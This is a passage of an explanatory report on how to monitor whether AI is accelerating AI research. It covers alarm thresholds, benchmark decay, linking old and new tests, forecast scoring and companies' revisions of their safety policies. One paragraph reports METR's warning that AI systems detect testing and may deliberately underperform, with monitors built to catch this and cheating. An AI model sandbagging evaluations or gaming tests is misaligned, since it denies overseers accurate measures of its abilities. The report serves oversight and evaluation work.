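| Cut-off 3 | The reviewers see at least a two-thirds chance that the pace has doubled and that AI is a major cause. |
| Response 3 | The company waits 90 days before using any much stronger model for AI research. A regulator may shorten or extend the wait and must publish its reasons. |
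| Missing data | The evaluator enters x = 1 until the figure arrives. Two missing quarters in a row trigger response 2. A test on which the newest model scores above 95% counts as missing. |

A and B count as one source because both depend on the same models. With three indicators, the first cut-off would produce a false alarm about every three years, which is acceptable when the only response is to measure more.

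Entering x = 1 treats a missing figure as if the pace had doubled, and the company can correct the entry at any time by supplying the figure.

If A followed the invented series from earlier, closer measurement would begin after quarter 8, a year after the pace doubled. The outside review would begin after quarter 12 at the latest, and up to a year earlier if the agents' use of computing power had also risen sharply.

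## How should the monitoring rules change as evidence arrives?

A monitoring rule that lasts for years will need changes. Tests become less useful, analysts discover mistakes, and a threshold that looked sensible in 2025 may turn out to be too high or too low. But a company can also change a rule to escape an alarm, and its staff may sincerely believe they are only correcting a mistake. The rule should therefore include, from the start, a procedure for revising it.

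### Beliefs, measures and thresholds

The simplest revision is to change the forecast and leave the rule alone. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Because the milestone stayed the same, readers can see exactly how far the forecast moved.

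Repairing a measure is riskier. METR (2026) fixed a mistake in the statistical model behind its time horizons, and the fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. The fix lowered older models' horizons by less, so it also made the trend slightly flatter.

Changing a threshold needs the strongest safeguards because it can cancel an alarm without any new evidence about AI. A change of belief needs little more than a dated record. Repairs are harder to classify because some have the same effect as changing a threshold. For example, if the threshold is an acceleration factor of 2 and a correction lowers the measured factor from 2.1 to 1.9, the alarm turns off even though the threshold is the same. Any repair that switches an alarm on or off should therefore go through the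 same process as a threshold change.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems it had helped create in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

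That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the test. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed around 50 of the flawed problems. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, or the answers may have been in its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

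OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An observer who had dropped the old test for the new one would have had no sound measure of either period.

A series can also break while its name stays the same. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the test "flawed" and notes that in February 2026 it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the problems. A score from March may therefore not be comparable with one from January.

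### Linking an old test to a new one

The remedy is to run both tests on the same models for a while and publish both sets of results. METR did this in January 2026, when it replaced its original time-horizon tasks with a larger set. The table shows results for four of the models that METR tested on both task sets.

| Model | 50% horizon, old version | 50% horizon, new version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
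| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Someone who compared GPT-5's figure from the old version with Opus 4.5's figure from the new version would see the horizon grow 2.3-fold. With both models measured on the same version, it grew 2.1-fold on the old one and only 1.5-fold on the new one.

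The ratio of new to old estimates runs from 0.65 for GPT-4 to 1.55 for GPT-5, so multiplying the old series by a single ratio, as statisticians often do to link two versions of a price index, would not work here. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, which made the trend steeper and cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. An analyst who overlooked the change of version would get an acceleration factor of 165/131 = 1.26, although only the measurement had changed.

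METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers them an improvement overall. It had changed its testing software at the same time, so it also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The software explained only a small part of the difference. This check was useful because the effects of the two changes could not otherwise be separated.

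The link is still incomplete. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it attached the old estimates to the new series. Companies could greatly improve such links by keeping old models available to evaluators after they stop selling them.

The overlap also has to begin before the old test fails. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the new set of tasks as nearly saturated. At that rate, evaluators need to be building the next test by the time they introduce the current one.

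### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. His example was monetary policy, but people now usually apply Goodhart's law to any measure that loses its value when it becomes a target.

Suppose a company has 100 hours of research time. An hour of general research raises both a model's real ability and its test score by 0.1 points. An hour of tuning to the test raises the score by 0.3 points but doesn't change ability. While nobody cares about the test, the company does only general research, and ability and score both rise by 10 points. Once the score matters to investors, the company spends half its time on tuning, so the score rises by 20 points and ability by 5. An outsider who tracks only the score would think progress had doubled, when the model's ability is improving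 half as fast as before.

A threshold can create the opposite pressure, and the models might also distort the result. METR warns that AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them and that capable ones may deliberately underperform. It has improved the automated monitors that look for this and for cheating.

Secret tests are the most direct defense against tuning. OpenAI recommends password protection for published test sets and "canary strings", unusual phrases that let developers find a test in their training data and remove it. Even a secret test slowly becomes less reliable, because the company learns a little from each score about what works.

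Rotating the tasks slows this down. An evaluator could replace a third of them each year with tasks from a hidden reserve and use the remaining two thirds to link scores from one year to the next.

Neither defense helps if the test measures the wrong thing, so evaluators also need to compare scores with outcomes. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not accept many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench. For AI research, a good outcome to check is how much computing power a company needs to reach a given result. If scores on research tasks climb steeply but the computing power needed falls no faster than before, the scores probably exaggerate how much AI is helping.

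### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Forecasts make it harder to revise one's views conveniently, provided they come with a probability, a date and a named source that will settle the question. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual way to score them in 1950:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The predictions and outcomes below are invented.

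| Prediction for the end of 2027 | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public capability index score reaches 190 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Anthropic reports research tasks that AI does from start to finish | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| An outside review finds a doubled pace at a second company | 90% | No | 0.81 |

The average score is 0.31, which is worse than the forecaster would have got by saying 50% every time. Two of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, but one confident mistake outweighed them.

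Observers can also use scores to estimate how far to adjust. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance that progress will double in speed and another gives 20%. If the speed does double, their scores are 0.04 and 0.64. By Bayes' rule, an observer who had trusted them equally should now favor the first expert's view by 4 to 1.

When forecasts don't include probabilities, their success rate depends heavily on how the grader treats near misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

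#### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which a takeoff happens during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, graded its first predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. The group's second grading, later in 2026, gave 70% to 90%, but it left out some of the older predictions.

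One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. By the arithmetic above, 85% was slightly more than a model could score without passing some of the flawed problems. The miss is therefore partly due to flaws in the test, and the group's other measures are better evidence about the pace of progress.

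The group then adjusted its dates. At the 65% pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group expected it to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

By November, that adjustment looked too large for at least one prediction. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, and in February the group considered this measure behind schedule. METR's central estimates for Anthropic in October imply that AI was about doubling the speed of algorithmic progress there, if algorithms account for two thirds of ordinary progress. The prediction was therefore roughly on schedule at Anthropic, although this depends on METR's rough guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

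#### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which was probably too low. The earlier calculation from METR's estimates puts AI's contribution at about 1.67 times, although the low end of METR's range gives 1.23, which is within Greenblatt's range. As far as Mowshowitz reports, Greenblatt gave no public probability for his range, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. If he had given it 80%, its score against METR's central estimate would be 0.64.

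Greenblatt's reasoning is still useful because he published the intermediate steps. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that in early April AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. Critics can therefore ask whether the engineering figure was too low, whether it rose quickly after April, or whether the conversion to overall progress was wrong.

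A Redwood Research piece went further that month by naming evidence that would radically shorten its author's timelines, namely that AI was really as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast. METR's central estimates imply an uplift of about that size by October. Stating the condition in April made it much harder to dismiss such a result in November.

### Planning to change the plan

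Planners in other fields have methods for revising a plan when nobody can assign reliable probabilities. In James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which grew out of RAND Corporation work for the US Army, planners list the assumptions their plan depends on. For each assumption that might fail, they choose a signpost, which is something observable that would show it failing. For example, many company safety plans assume that people still direct AI research. A good signpost would be the first research tasks that AI completes from start to finish. Anthropic found no such tasks in August. Later planners added triggers, the signpost values that require action.

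Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, added a map of possible routes from one action to the next. For each action, planners estimate the conditions under which it would stop being good enough, and which other actions could replace it. They have to start switching early enough to build the replacement before those conditions arrive.

For example, the Thames Barrier has protected London from storm surges since the early 1980s, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. Since nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, England's Environment Agency published a plan in 2012 that kept several long-term options open, including improving the Barrier and building a new one. The agency monitors ten indicators, such as sea level and the condition of the defenses, and reviews the plan at set intervals. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the defenses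 upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the date for choosing a long-term option, which has to be ready by 2070.

The time needed to build something determines when to decide:

trigger = limit − (rate of change × time needed to respond)

Suppose the old barrier becomes inadequate after another 60 centimeters of sea-level rise, and a new one takes 30 years to build. If the sea rises 1 centimeter a year, the city must decide when it has risen 30 centimeters. If it rises 1.5 centimeters a year, the city must decide at 15 centimeters.

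The same formula applies to AI. If a company needs precautions that take nine months to prepare, and must have them in place before its models reach 200 on a capability index, it should start preparing at about 189 if the index rises 15 points a year, and at 177.5 if it rises 30. Triggers should therefore be lower when progress is faster, and a company that proposes to raise one during an acceleration needs an unusually good reason.

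### Have companies moved their thresholds?

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than most, and some of the changes came suspiciously close to when the old wording would have mattered. In May 2025 it changed the security rules for AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections for more dangerous models, so that the protections no longer had to stop employees from stealing a model if they had access to the systems that process it. Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement about a week before announcing that the protections were in place. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt doubted this because outsiders did not know how many employees had such access, a number Anthropic could have published.

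The thresholds for AI research changed too. In March 2025, Anthropic had separate thresholds for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and AI that dramatically accelerated progress. By February 2026, it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of its research threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has no separate entry-level threshold. Replacing the entire research staff is a much higher bar than automating entry-level research, although doubling the pace of progress also meets the new threshold.

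The largest change was to the response. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026 because, Anthropic says, if one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

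Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes Anthropic for abandoning commitments that others had relied on. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version of the policy and was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it does not fully explain the timing. The company had competitors in 2023 as well, and it acknowledges in the policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen". By 2026, however, keeping the promise might soon have required a large sacrifice. Still, Anthropic disclosed the change early, as a company should when it expects to break a promise.

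Later events also suggest that Anthropic was not simply avoiding an alarm. Cotra notes that its prospectus said in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and the company determined that month that it had. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic having loosened some burdensome obligations as they came closer to taking effect, while keeping a threshold it was willing to say publicly it had crossed. To judge any particular change, outsiders would need to see the same models assessed under both the old and new wordings.

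Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Writing these conditions down in advance makes it easier to spot a revision made for convenience, although OpenAI still decides for itself whether it has met them.

### A revision clause

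The sample rule in the previous section had no instructions for revision. These would fill the gap, again with illustrative numbers.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Any change | The company publishes a dated version that marks every altered word, gives the reason, and names a result that would show the change was a mistake. |
| A new test or definition | The evaluator publishes results under the old and new versions for four quarters. During that time, an alarm under either one counts. |
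| A stricter threshold | It takes effect immediately. |
| A looser threshold | An outside evaluator and the regulator must both approve it, and it takes effect 90 days later. |
| A looser threshold when any cumulative sum is above 1 | The company must wait until the sum falls back, unless a second evaluator also approves. |
| A calculation error | The evaluator corrects it at once and publishes both figures. If the correction cancels an alarm, the response continues until a second evaluator has checked it. |

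Outside approval matters most for looser thresholds because the company gains from them. But the safeguards also mean that a threshold set too low will cause needless work for at least three months before anyone can raise it. Counting alarms under two versions also produces more false alarms. If each version alone has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance during a year of overlap is at most 20%, and usually less because both versions use much of the same data.
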